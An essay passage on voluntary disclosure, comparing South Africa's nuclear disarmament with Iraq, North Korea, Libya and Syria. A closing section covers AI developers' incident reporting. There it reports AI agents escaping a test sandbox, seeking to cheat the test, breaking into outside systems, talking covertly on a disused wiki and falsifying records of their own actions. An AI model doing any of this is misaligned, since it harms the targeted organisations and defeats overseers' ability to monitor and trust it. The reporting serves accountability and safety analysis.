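South Africa was partly lucky in its evidence, because the enrichment plant's old logs had survived. The records gave stronger evidence that the declared uranium and weapons were real than that nothing was missing, and the uranium-235 balance was imprecise. Precision also affects the incentive to disclose. According to Richarson, Verrecchia found in 1990 that withholding information hurts a firm more when the information is precise. By the same reasoning, a state that has only a rough figure gains less by disclosing it.

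South Africa had to make the embarrassing admission that it had built nuclear weapons before anyone could check that they were gone. Its best evidence included records such as a bomb's log book, which officials could not show inspectors without revealing that there had been a bomb. In Milgrom's model, a salesman likewise reports unfavourable facts when he knows the buyer will otherwise assume something worse.

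In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers check the seller's claims themselves, so the models don't need a separate inspector. Other governments could not read South Africa's plant records or see its weapon designs, so they had to rely on the IAEA. South Africa had to trust the agency to keep its secrets, and other governments had to trust it to detect deception. Both had reason to doubt it, since newspapers had obtained details of the uranium in 1992 and the agency had recently missed Iraq's weapons programme. The IAEA regained some credibility by asking for more records than South Africa first offered and testing whether they were authentic.

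The fourth condition changed most. If Stumpf is right that other countries would have shunned apartheid South Africa whatever it signed, v was close to zero until de Klerk took office, and good evidence would have gained the country very little. De Klerk's reforms gave other governments a reason to reward South Africa if they believed its claims.

The programme was at serious risk of exposure by 1993. Western intelligence had already led inspectors to Building 5000, about a thousand people had worked on the programme, and the ANC was likely to take power soon. This risk gave de Klerk a reason to speak and also made his account more believable. He knew that his opponents would probably soon control the files, the staff and the uranium, so a false declaration would have had to get past them as well as the IAEA.

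### Where the models fit badly

The simplest models can't explain why South Africa waited so long. In the apple example, the seller discloses as soon as he sees that the buyer will assume the worst. By late 1991 South Africa had listed its HEU, still had its records and wanted acceptance abroad, but de Klerk did not admit until March 1993 that the uranium had been for nuclear weapons.

Disclosure had fewer drawbacks for the government in 1993 than in 1991, which explains part of the delay. In 1991 the government feared inspections like those in Iraq and political trouble at home, and Armscor still had designs to destroy. By early 1993 most of those designs were gone and the risk of exposure had grown. A government that expects the drawbacks of disclosure to shrink can gain by waiting, as long as nobody exposes it first. This account is plausible, but nobody measured the drawbacks, and unmeasured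 drawbacks could be used to explain a delay of almost any length. Stumpf also gave his reasons for the silence after it had ended.

The economist Bird notes that the classic models assume a single period and costs that everyone knows. His model has several periods and uncertain costs, which is closer to South Africa's position. Outsiders could not tell whether the government was silent because it had kept a bomb or because an admission would cause a political backlash. Silence therefore did less damage than it would have if they had known the government's costs.

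The IAEA's duty of confidentiality also protected the government, because inspectors could not publish their suspicions. South Africa received a fairly favourable assessment in September 1992 without explaining the uranium, so for a time it gained much of the benefit of disclosure without all of the drawbacks.

Grossman and Milgrom also rule out lying. Grossman defends this assumption by arguing that a seller would guarantee any true claim, so buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as silence. Governments cannot offer such a guarantee for most of what they say. South African officials gave a misleading answer at Vastrap in 1992, and de Klerk overstated how completely the weapons had been dismantled. Inspectors had to judge whether each statement was true before considering what it left out.

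Assuming the worst can also lead to the wrong answer, because a vague answer is strong evidence of guilt only when an innocent speaker would have no reason to give it. When asked about the double flash of September 1979, senior officials repeatedly said that South Africa had never used information from a nuclear test. Grossman's buyer would notice that they could have said "we never tested" and conclude that South Africa had tested. Yet the enrichment records suggest that it probably did not have enough HEU for a test. The officials may have chosen their words to protect a foreign partner, or only because someone had told them what to say.

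The models also treat a state as a single actor that knows everything it has. The officials responsible for South Africa's declaration did not know that Somchem was working with depleted uranium. Nor could the government have disclosed what private engineers would later build for Libya. An honest government can therefore give an incomplete account, and inspectors who find the gap may mistake it for deceit.

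Finally, unravelling can stop once the most important audience is satisfied. South Africa gave the IAEA the size of its HEU stock thirty-five years ago but still keeps the figure secret from the public. Publishing the figure would gain the country little, because the IAEA already knows it and few of the governments that deal with South Africa take its silence to mean that it is hiding a bomb.

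## Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria compared with South Africa

South Africa's record alone can't show that openness led other governments to believe the country, because so much else there was changing at the same time. A comparison with four other states that hid nuclear work provides a rough test. Iraq and North Korea came under close inspection in the same years as South Africa, partly by the same people. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and Syria's new government opened its predecessor's sites to inspectors in 2025 and 2026.

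*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a comparison of South Africa with Iraq, North Korea and Libya, finds that the key factor in the inspections was the state's willingness to show that it was complying, and that technical capability never limited them. The length of the inspections fits this finding. But a government with little left to hide is usually more willing to let inspectors in, so the finding doesn't settle whether willingness alone persuades anyone.

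### Iraq: weapons destroyed without witnesses

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and to give them up under international supervision. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear programme and a new UN commission for the rest. Iraq declared some of what it had and hid the rest. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, along with many of the records. It admitted some of this destruction in March 1992, but did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995.

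South Africa had also destroyed weapons and papers before inspectors arrived. But no rule required it to wait for them, and it kept plant logs, weapon log books and numbered parts. Each time Iraq destroyed a weapon in secret, it broke a Security Council order and destroyed its best proof that the weapon was gone.

Above all, Iraq could no longer prove quantities. It said that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991. Hans Blix, who then led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had offered little evidence of how much anthrax it had made and no convincing evidence of its destruction. Soil from a disposal pit can show that soldiers poured anthrax there, but not how much. Similarly, fragments of destroyed bombs can show the minimum number that Iraq destroyed, but not whether it kept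 others.

After August 1995, inspectors also had good reason to suspect that any missing Iraqi records were still hidden somewhere. That month, after the official who had run the weapons programmes defected, Iraq led them to a chicken farm where it said he had hidden more than half a million pages of documents.

The nuclear inspections went better. According to Kelley, Iraq reversed course in 2003 and cooperated extensively, and the IAEA thoroughly documented that the country had no nuclear programme of any kind. The old one had ended in the early 1990s. Physical evidence probably explains why the nuclear inspections got so much further than the biological ones, since both dealt with the same government, which had lied about both subjects and faced the same threat of war. A nuclear programme leaves large buildings, special machines and uranium that inspectors can weigh, while a biological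 programme can leave very little.

The American and British governments did not accept the nuclear result either. American officials pointed to aluminium tubes that they thought were for enrichment centrifuges, and to documents about uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Afterwards, the invaders' own search team found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. One lesson Kelley lists is that even a successful denuclearisation may not be accepted by everyone.

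Saddam Hussein had a reason to leave some doubt about Iraq's weapons. He later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. South Africa had no such enemy by the time it invited the IAEA in.

### North Korea: a declaration the samples contradicted

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It submitted its initial report that May, about six months after South Africa did. North Korea declared in the report that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

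Inspectors took smears from equipment in the plant that had separated the plutonium, and laboratories used them to work out when the separation had happened. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into the element americium with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After t years the ratio of americium atoms to the remaining plutonium-241 atoms is

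americium / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1.

A sample measured in mid-1992 should therefore show a ratio of about 10 per cent if the separation was two years earlier. A ratio of 5 per cent would indicate 1991, and 16 per cent 1989. If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead they indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The waste was also inconsistent with North Korea's declaration. Plutonium and the waste from separating it come from the same dissolved fuel, so both should contain the same mixture of plutonium isotopes. The mixtures in North Korea's samples did not match, which meant that there was other plutonium from the fuel that produced the sampled waste, and other waste from separating the sampled plutonium. The measurements could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

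The IAEA could have learned more from the rest of the waste, which mattered as much to this calculation as the tails did in South Africa. American satellite pictures showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. In February 1993 Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. On 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT.

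South Africa and North Korea are the most similar of the five cases. The IAEA was checking the completeness of both countries' first declarations at the same time, and it found a discrepancy in each. South Africa's may have been larger, at up to about four significant quantities, but an error in measuring the tails could explain it. Measurement error could not explain North Korea's, because it had declared one separation and the evidence indicated three. South Africa gave inspectors more records, while North Korea denied them access to the two sites where they might have resolved the discrepancy.

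Perricos, who inspected in both countries, says in the PNNL conversations that "the more transparency we have, the more we can accept certain things that exist". This is the most direct testimony that openness itself changed what inspectors were willing to believe. It also suggests that a government open about most things might get the benefit of the doubt on the one thing it was hiding.

North Korea lost credibility by refusing, but it could still bargain. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* points out that the state under inspection gained leverage because other governments badly wanted to stop such programmes. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. The IAEA has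 never verified North Korea's 1992 declaration.

### Libya: a confession to people who knew most of it

Libya approached British officials about its secret weapons programmes in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was about to begin. In October, Western governments diverted a ship that was carrying parts for Libyan enrichment machines. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear programme. Kelley describes the programme as failing and says that Western intelligence agencies already knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the Khan network.

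Admitting what the other side already knows isn't strong evidence of honesty. But Libya also handed over drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb, which Kelley says surprised everyone. These are better evidence of good faith than the machines, because Libya could probably have kept them without anyone noticing. Two inspectors from nuclear-weapon states, both cleared to see weapon designs, studied the drawings and then searched Libya for the means to build the bomb.

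After Libya's announcement, the United States removed the country's most sensitive equipment and material, so other governments did not have to take much on trust. They had to trust South Africa more, because it kept its HEU. In September 2008, less than five years after the announcement, the IAEA reported that it would return to routine inspections in Libya.

### Syria: a new government opens old sites

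In 2007 Israel bombed an unfinished building at Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government levelled the site, said the building had been military and non-nuclear, and never fully answered the IAEA's questions. In 2011 the IAEA judged that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

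The Syrian case hardly advanced for more than a decade. The *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Syria* (EEAS, 2025) dates the first progress to 2024, when inspectors visited three related sites. Rebels overthrew Assad in December of that year. Samples from one of the three sites contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel (Arms Control Today, 2025). In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to give the IAEA unrestricted access. The agreement covered four locations, according to Kroepke's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (2025).

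On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about another undeclared site and invited inspectors to examine it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. The Turkish newspaper Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* breaks this down into 8,808 fuel rods weighing about 55 tonnes, and 18 tonnes of scrap and waste. At Deir ez-Zor, Syrian and IAEA experts began digging under the reinforced concrete, and by 29 August they had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Inspectors also visited two other locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

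The rods weigh a little over 6 kilograms each, about the same as those in the core of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, which holds about 8,000 rods with roughly 50 tonnes of natural uranium. This supports the long-standing suspicion that North Korea helped build the Syrian reactor, but does not prove it. Al-Monitor reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, said in September that nobody had asked him to investigate that connection further.

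On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the case without objection. In its resolution, the Board cancelled the 2011 finding, told Syria that it "remains bound" by its obligations, and asked Grossi to keep reporting on the excavation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026). Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that five days later Syria's foreign minister told the IAEA's General Conference that his government had also supplied the design information and inventory reports the agency had wanted since 2011.

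The IAEA said that it had resolved its questions about the issues "previously reported" to the Board, in wording quoted by Al-Monitor, but it did not say that Syria's whole declaration was complete. In *Syria*, her statement to the Board for the United Kingdom, Farrey (2026) supported closing the case but still wanted to know where the uranium had come from. She also asked Syria to accept an Additional Protocol, as South Africa had done in 2002.

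Syria says the uranium will stay in the country under IAEA supervision, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The Algemeiner's opinion piece *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past* objects that Syria has no use for the rods and that someone might divert them. But the rods are natural uranium, which can't fuel a bomb without much further processing, so they are much less dangerous than South Africa's highly enriched uranium.

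It is unclear how voluntary the July letter was. In a joint statement with the IAEA, quoted by The New Region, Syria's foreign minister said the country had acted "on its own initiative". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives a different account, which concerns a location called Site 99. Israeli officials told Axios that their forces had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell, to stop anyone reaching nuclear material inside, and that Israel had threatened to bomb it again. When American officials raised the matter, the Syrians said they had not known the material was there. In the summer of 2026 Israel detected movements near the site and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the material. Washington asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA.

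Ynetnews points out that the IAEA's report does not say whether Site 99 is the place that Syria declared, though it probably is. Axios reported on 10 August that Syria and the IAEA had reached their agreement three weeks earlier, within a few days of the July letter. If Site 99 is the declared place, Syria told the IAEA about a site that two foreign governments were already watching, one of which had threatened to attack it. The new government did have a choice about the digging at Deir ez-Zor, and Assad's government had refused for years to allow anything like it. But the new government's disclosures exposed the misconduct of a regime its leaders had overthrown, so they embarrassed it much less than de Klerk's admission embarrassed him.

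### What five cases can and cannot show

The table gives the position in the main nuclear inquiry in each country.

| | South Africa | Iraq | North Korea | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the process | The government, under growing suspicion | The UN Security Council, after a war | The IAEA, checking a first declaration | The government, in secret talks with Britain and the United States | The IAEA in 2008; the new government revived it in 2025 |
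| Legal mandate | Safeguards agreement, plus an invitation | Security Council resolutions | Safeguards agreement | Safeguards agreement, plus Libya's consent | Safeguards agreement, plus an invitation |
| Surviving records | Good for the enrichment plant, partial for the weapons | Many nuclear papers, some of them seized or hidden until 1995 | Few shown to inspectors | Bomb drawings and imported equipment | Unclear for papers; fuel and buried reactor parts survive |
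| Access | Nearly everything inspectors asked for | Obstructed for years, extensive in 2003 | Refused at the two decisive sites | Wide | Refused until 2024, wide from 2025 |
| Time to a conclusion | About 2 years for the HEU, 19 for the whole country | About 6 years for a coherent picture, confirmed in 2003 | None after 34 years | Under 5 years | 15 years after the breach finding, 15 months after the access agreement |
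| Who believed it | The IAEA and most governments | The IAEA, but not the American and British governments | Neither the IAEA nor most governments | The IAEA, Britain and the United States | The IAEA and all 35 members of its Board |

Governments broadly accepted the accounts of the three states that opened up and did not accept those of the other two. This is only limited evidence that openness made a difference. If it made none, and governments had believed three of the five states at random, they would still have picked those three one time in ten. Iraq is also hard to classify. If its cooperation in 2003 makes it an open state, there are four open states, and the chance that all three believed states would be among them rises to four in ten. The five states are also not a random sample, and anyone who judges how open each one was already knows the outcome.

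South Africa's openness coincided with other changes that might explain why other governments believed it. The country was moving to majority rule, and the main military threat it faced had just ended. Libya had neither advantage. Gaddafi stayed in power and had just watched the United States invade Iraq, yet other governments accepted his account. Syria changed its government but remained under Israeli threat. A new government and a reduced military threat may both make a state easier to believe, but these two cases suggest that neither is necessary.

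The influence of the audience's wishes is harder to rule out. By 1993 Western governments wanted South Africa's transition to succeed. Britain and the United States wanted to show that Libya could gain by giving up its weapons. The Trump administration had built a working relationship with al-Sharaa's government and presented the Syrian uranium as a success for its policy. In 2003 the American government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and no amount of access was likely to change that. In these five cases the states that opened up were also the ones that powerful governments had some reason to welcome, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of openness from the effect of those governments' wishes.

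Foreign intelligence also complicates the comparison. The United States and Britain knew a good deal about Libya before it confessed, and Israel and the United States knew about Site 99, so their agreement may have rested partly on what they already knew. South Africa received less help of this kind, since foreign intelligence agencies could not have told anyone how much HEU the pilot plant made in 1983.

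Comparisons within a single country are more informative because fewer things differ. Iraq had the same government and the same enemies during the nuclear and biological inquiries, but inspectors got much further where more physical evidence survived. In Syria, the same wreckage lay under the concrete at Deir ez-Zor in 2011 and 2026, and the IAEA reached a firm finding only when a government let it dig. Together, these comparisons are fairly strong evidence that access and surviving evidence help inspectors reach conclusions. The evidence that openness also persuades governments is much weaker, and Iraq's experience in 2003 counts against that claim.

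### Libya's fate as a warning

In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising against him, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had persuaded Libya to disarm in order to attack it later. By this argument, a ruler who admits to a weapons programme gives up both its secrecy and its protection in return for promises that other governments can break.

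The argument that Libya should have kept its nuclear programme has some force, because NATO would have been much more cautious about bombing a country with nuclear weapons, and nobody had given Gaddafi a binding guarantee. But Libya had no bomb and might never have built one, since its enrichment programme was not working and its suppliers were under surveillance. Keeping the programme would have meant continued sanctions and possibly an attack long before 2011. Gaddafi also got more than seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition in return for giving it up, and NATO intervened because of his violence against the uprising.

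The warning is also mainly about disarming, which is a separate decision from disclosing. Iraq gave up its weapons but could not prove it, and the United States invaded. Assad disclosed nothing, yet Israel bombed his reactor in 2007 and rebels overthrew him in 2024. A state that has already disarmed gains no protection from hiding the fact unless it wants an enemy to think it is still armed, and Saddam Hussein's experience shows how dangerous that can be. The two decisions are harder to separate for a state that still has its weapons, because admitting to the weapons invites pressure to give them up. De Klerk avoided that pressure by speaking only after South Africa's weapons were gone. North Korea still has its weapons, and Libya's experience gives it a strong reason to keep them.

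## What AI developers disclose beyond their legal duties

The companies that build the most advanced AI models face a choice much like South Africa's. They know far more about their models than outsiders do, and the law requires them to disclose only some of it. In July 2026, two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. Both published much more than American state law required, although OpenAI disclosed its model's break-in only after the victim had reported it.

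### What the law requires

The American states of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, which they call frontier models. The bill that rewrote New York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois uses the same thresholds, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes California's scope as similar to New York's.

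California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a report on each new model and a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But the law sets no particular standard for these documents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer only has to explain whether and how it deals with the risks, so a weak framework can satisfy the law if the developer describes it honestly and follows it.

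Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer follows its framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and the state attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice accept firmer deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next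 Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Supplying incomplete information is one of the grounds for a fine.

| Law | In effect | Deadline for incident reports | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | From January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
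| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California shares them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reports that passages may be blacked out as trade secrets even in those copies. The public gets only periodic summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The required report is also very short. New York asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that tells the public about an incident therefore goes beyond these state laws, even if it had to tell the state.

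New York and Illinois also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This should make voluntary statements on the subject a little more believable from 2027, because a developer that lies will risk a penalty.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the state laws

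In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were running as agents, meaning they could take actions on a computer without a person directing each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing their hacking ability under reduced safeguards. The agents escaped a test environment that should have been sealed and looked for ways to cheat on the test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in.

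Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the three state laws, which define a reportable incident identically. The definition covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet some of the conditions for the fourth kind but doubted it met them all. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

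Evidence published later makes this less clear. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, outside investigators reported that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. That looks much like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring. The breach would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the hardest condition to meet, though OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Snow gave his answer sixteen days before the public learned about the falsified records, which came to light because OpenAI had given the investigators access.

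Arnold and Llerena consider it a flaw that the laws require a developer to report an incident only once it knows the incident is grave, because officials need the report to judge how grave it is. They propose lighter but broader duties that cover unexpected events and security failures even when nobody has been harmed. They also want more information about unreleased models, which are often more capable than the public ones and run with fewer safeguards.

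The EU's rules have a similar gap. Article 55 applies once a developer has put a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main model was internal. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI did not describe that model as unreleased, so European law may have covered part of the incident.

### Four announcements compared

Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarms went off three days later. The developer Simon Willison pieced together what followed from a talk by OpenAI staff. According to his *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, and discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

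OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, a day after linking itself to the attack. This quick disclosure is weak evidence of a policy of openness, because the victim had already published its account. The victim also held records of the attack, which KQED puts at more than 17,000 automated actions, so it might well have traced the attack to OpenAI before long.

Anthropic was under less pressure. It says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its own test records. It began on 23 July, looked through 141,006 test runs, and found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

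Of the four announcements, Anthropic's is the best evidence that a developer will volunteer bad news. Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by not looking, or by telling only the victims what it found. California's law didn't require a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which adds that Meta disclosed a similar incident in the same period. The three break-ins might have come out anyway, since an outside testing company also knew about them and reporters had good reason to ask every developer the question OpenAI had just answered, but nobody had published anything about them.

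Anthropic's account is less reliable when it interprets the events. Anthropic calls them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to train a model to behave as its developer intends. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. However, in four of the six runs, a model called Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. In its detailed description, Anthropic says that in two of those runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In its later analysis, Anthropic gives that explanation for every run in which a model knowingly continued.

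The search also doesn't establish that there were only three incidents. Anthropic began it and published the results within a week, so software must have done most of the reading, and the company doesn't estimate how many cases it might have missed. Only about one run in 23,500 was affected, so a small gap in the search could have hidden another incident. IAEA inspectors in South Africa had the same difficulty establishing completeness.

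OpenAI published a fuller account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 26 August. It admitted that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, and that the managers who dealt with a related outage in July had not understood what this meant. Axios reported this failure under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Hugging Face could not have found any of this in its own records, so these admissions are better evidence of candour than the July announcement. However, OpenAI's staff knew about the warnings, and some might eventually have talked.

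The last case was much less voluntary. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged about 18,000 posts over two months on a disused German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The Next Web says Reuters had already established that the company's leaders knew weeks before they said anything. If so, they probably knew on 26 August, when OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face breach. That account could be accurate about the breach and still make OpenAI seem more open than it was.

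OpenAI also sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, and neither has explained which duty it was meant to fulfil. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

| Announcement | Who noticed first | Legal duty to report | Was exposure already likely? |
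|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 21 July | Hugging Face | None under California law; unclear in the EU | Yes, the victim had gone public |
| Anthropic on its own tests, 30 July | Anthropic | None under California law | Possible, but the victims it reached had noticed nothing |
| OpenAI's full account, 26 August | OpenAI staff, who saw warning signs in May | No state duty to publish these details | Less likely for the internal warnings |
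| OpenAI on the German wiki, 5 September | Outside researchers | Unclear; OpenAI filed a report in the EU | It had already happened |

### What the outside investigators could see

Three outside researchers published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's full account. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

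OpenAI allowed the researchers to investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also could not examine the company's response or its plans for preventing another incident. They could therefore report on the models' behaviour but say very little about the company's. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

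The IAEA had accepted similar limits in South Africa but did not mention them in its public report. Wijk and colleagues state theirs in the opening pages, so readers can see at once which questions the investigation could not answer.

The METR and Redwood researchers had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a wider set of transcripts after they questioned how it had assembled the data and later said the data was incomplete. The IAEA obtained more plant records from South Africa in much the same way. The agency could also rely on a safeguards agreement if the invitation ended, whereas METR and Redwood had only OpenAI's consent.

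The investigators' freedom to publish was also limited. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report contained more than a hundred. It also commented on emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Such a statement is a useful safeguard because a developer that cut something important would have to accept a public note saying so.

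The records were harder to trust than South Africa's plant logs because the agents under investigation had learned to alter some of their own transcripts. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their main findings are probably right despite both problems, because thousands of messages on the board support them, but the exact counts are less reliable.

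METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. It depends more heavily on the company for access. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A developer can choose another evaluator or have none, whereas South Africa could not have replaced the IAEA with a friendlier inspectorate, because the NPT names the IAEA.

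One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has to plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself proposes deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. OpenAI had excluded both questions in August.

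Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could run the models involved. About a month later, Anthropic still described this review as planned.

### The audits that Illinois will require

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The governor of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), ten days before Hugging Face reported the breach.

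The following details come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates its signature. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

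These terms are stronger than METR's because the developer can't refuse the audit or confine it to a few convenient weeks. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed.

The audit also tests only whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and model reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would presumably examine the developer's procedures for handling incidents, which the framework must describe, but would not have to establish whether the developer had reported every incident. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good, so a developer could pass while running risky tests, as long as it had described its practices accurately and followed them.

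### Whether developers gain by being open

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to start searching two days later, and at least two organisations learned of break-ins they had missed. Once several developers have admitted to such incidents, staying silent looks worse for the rest, as it did for South Africa.

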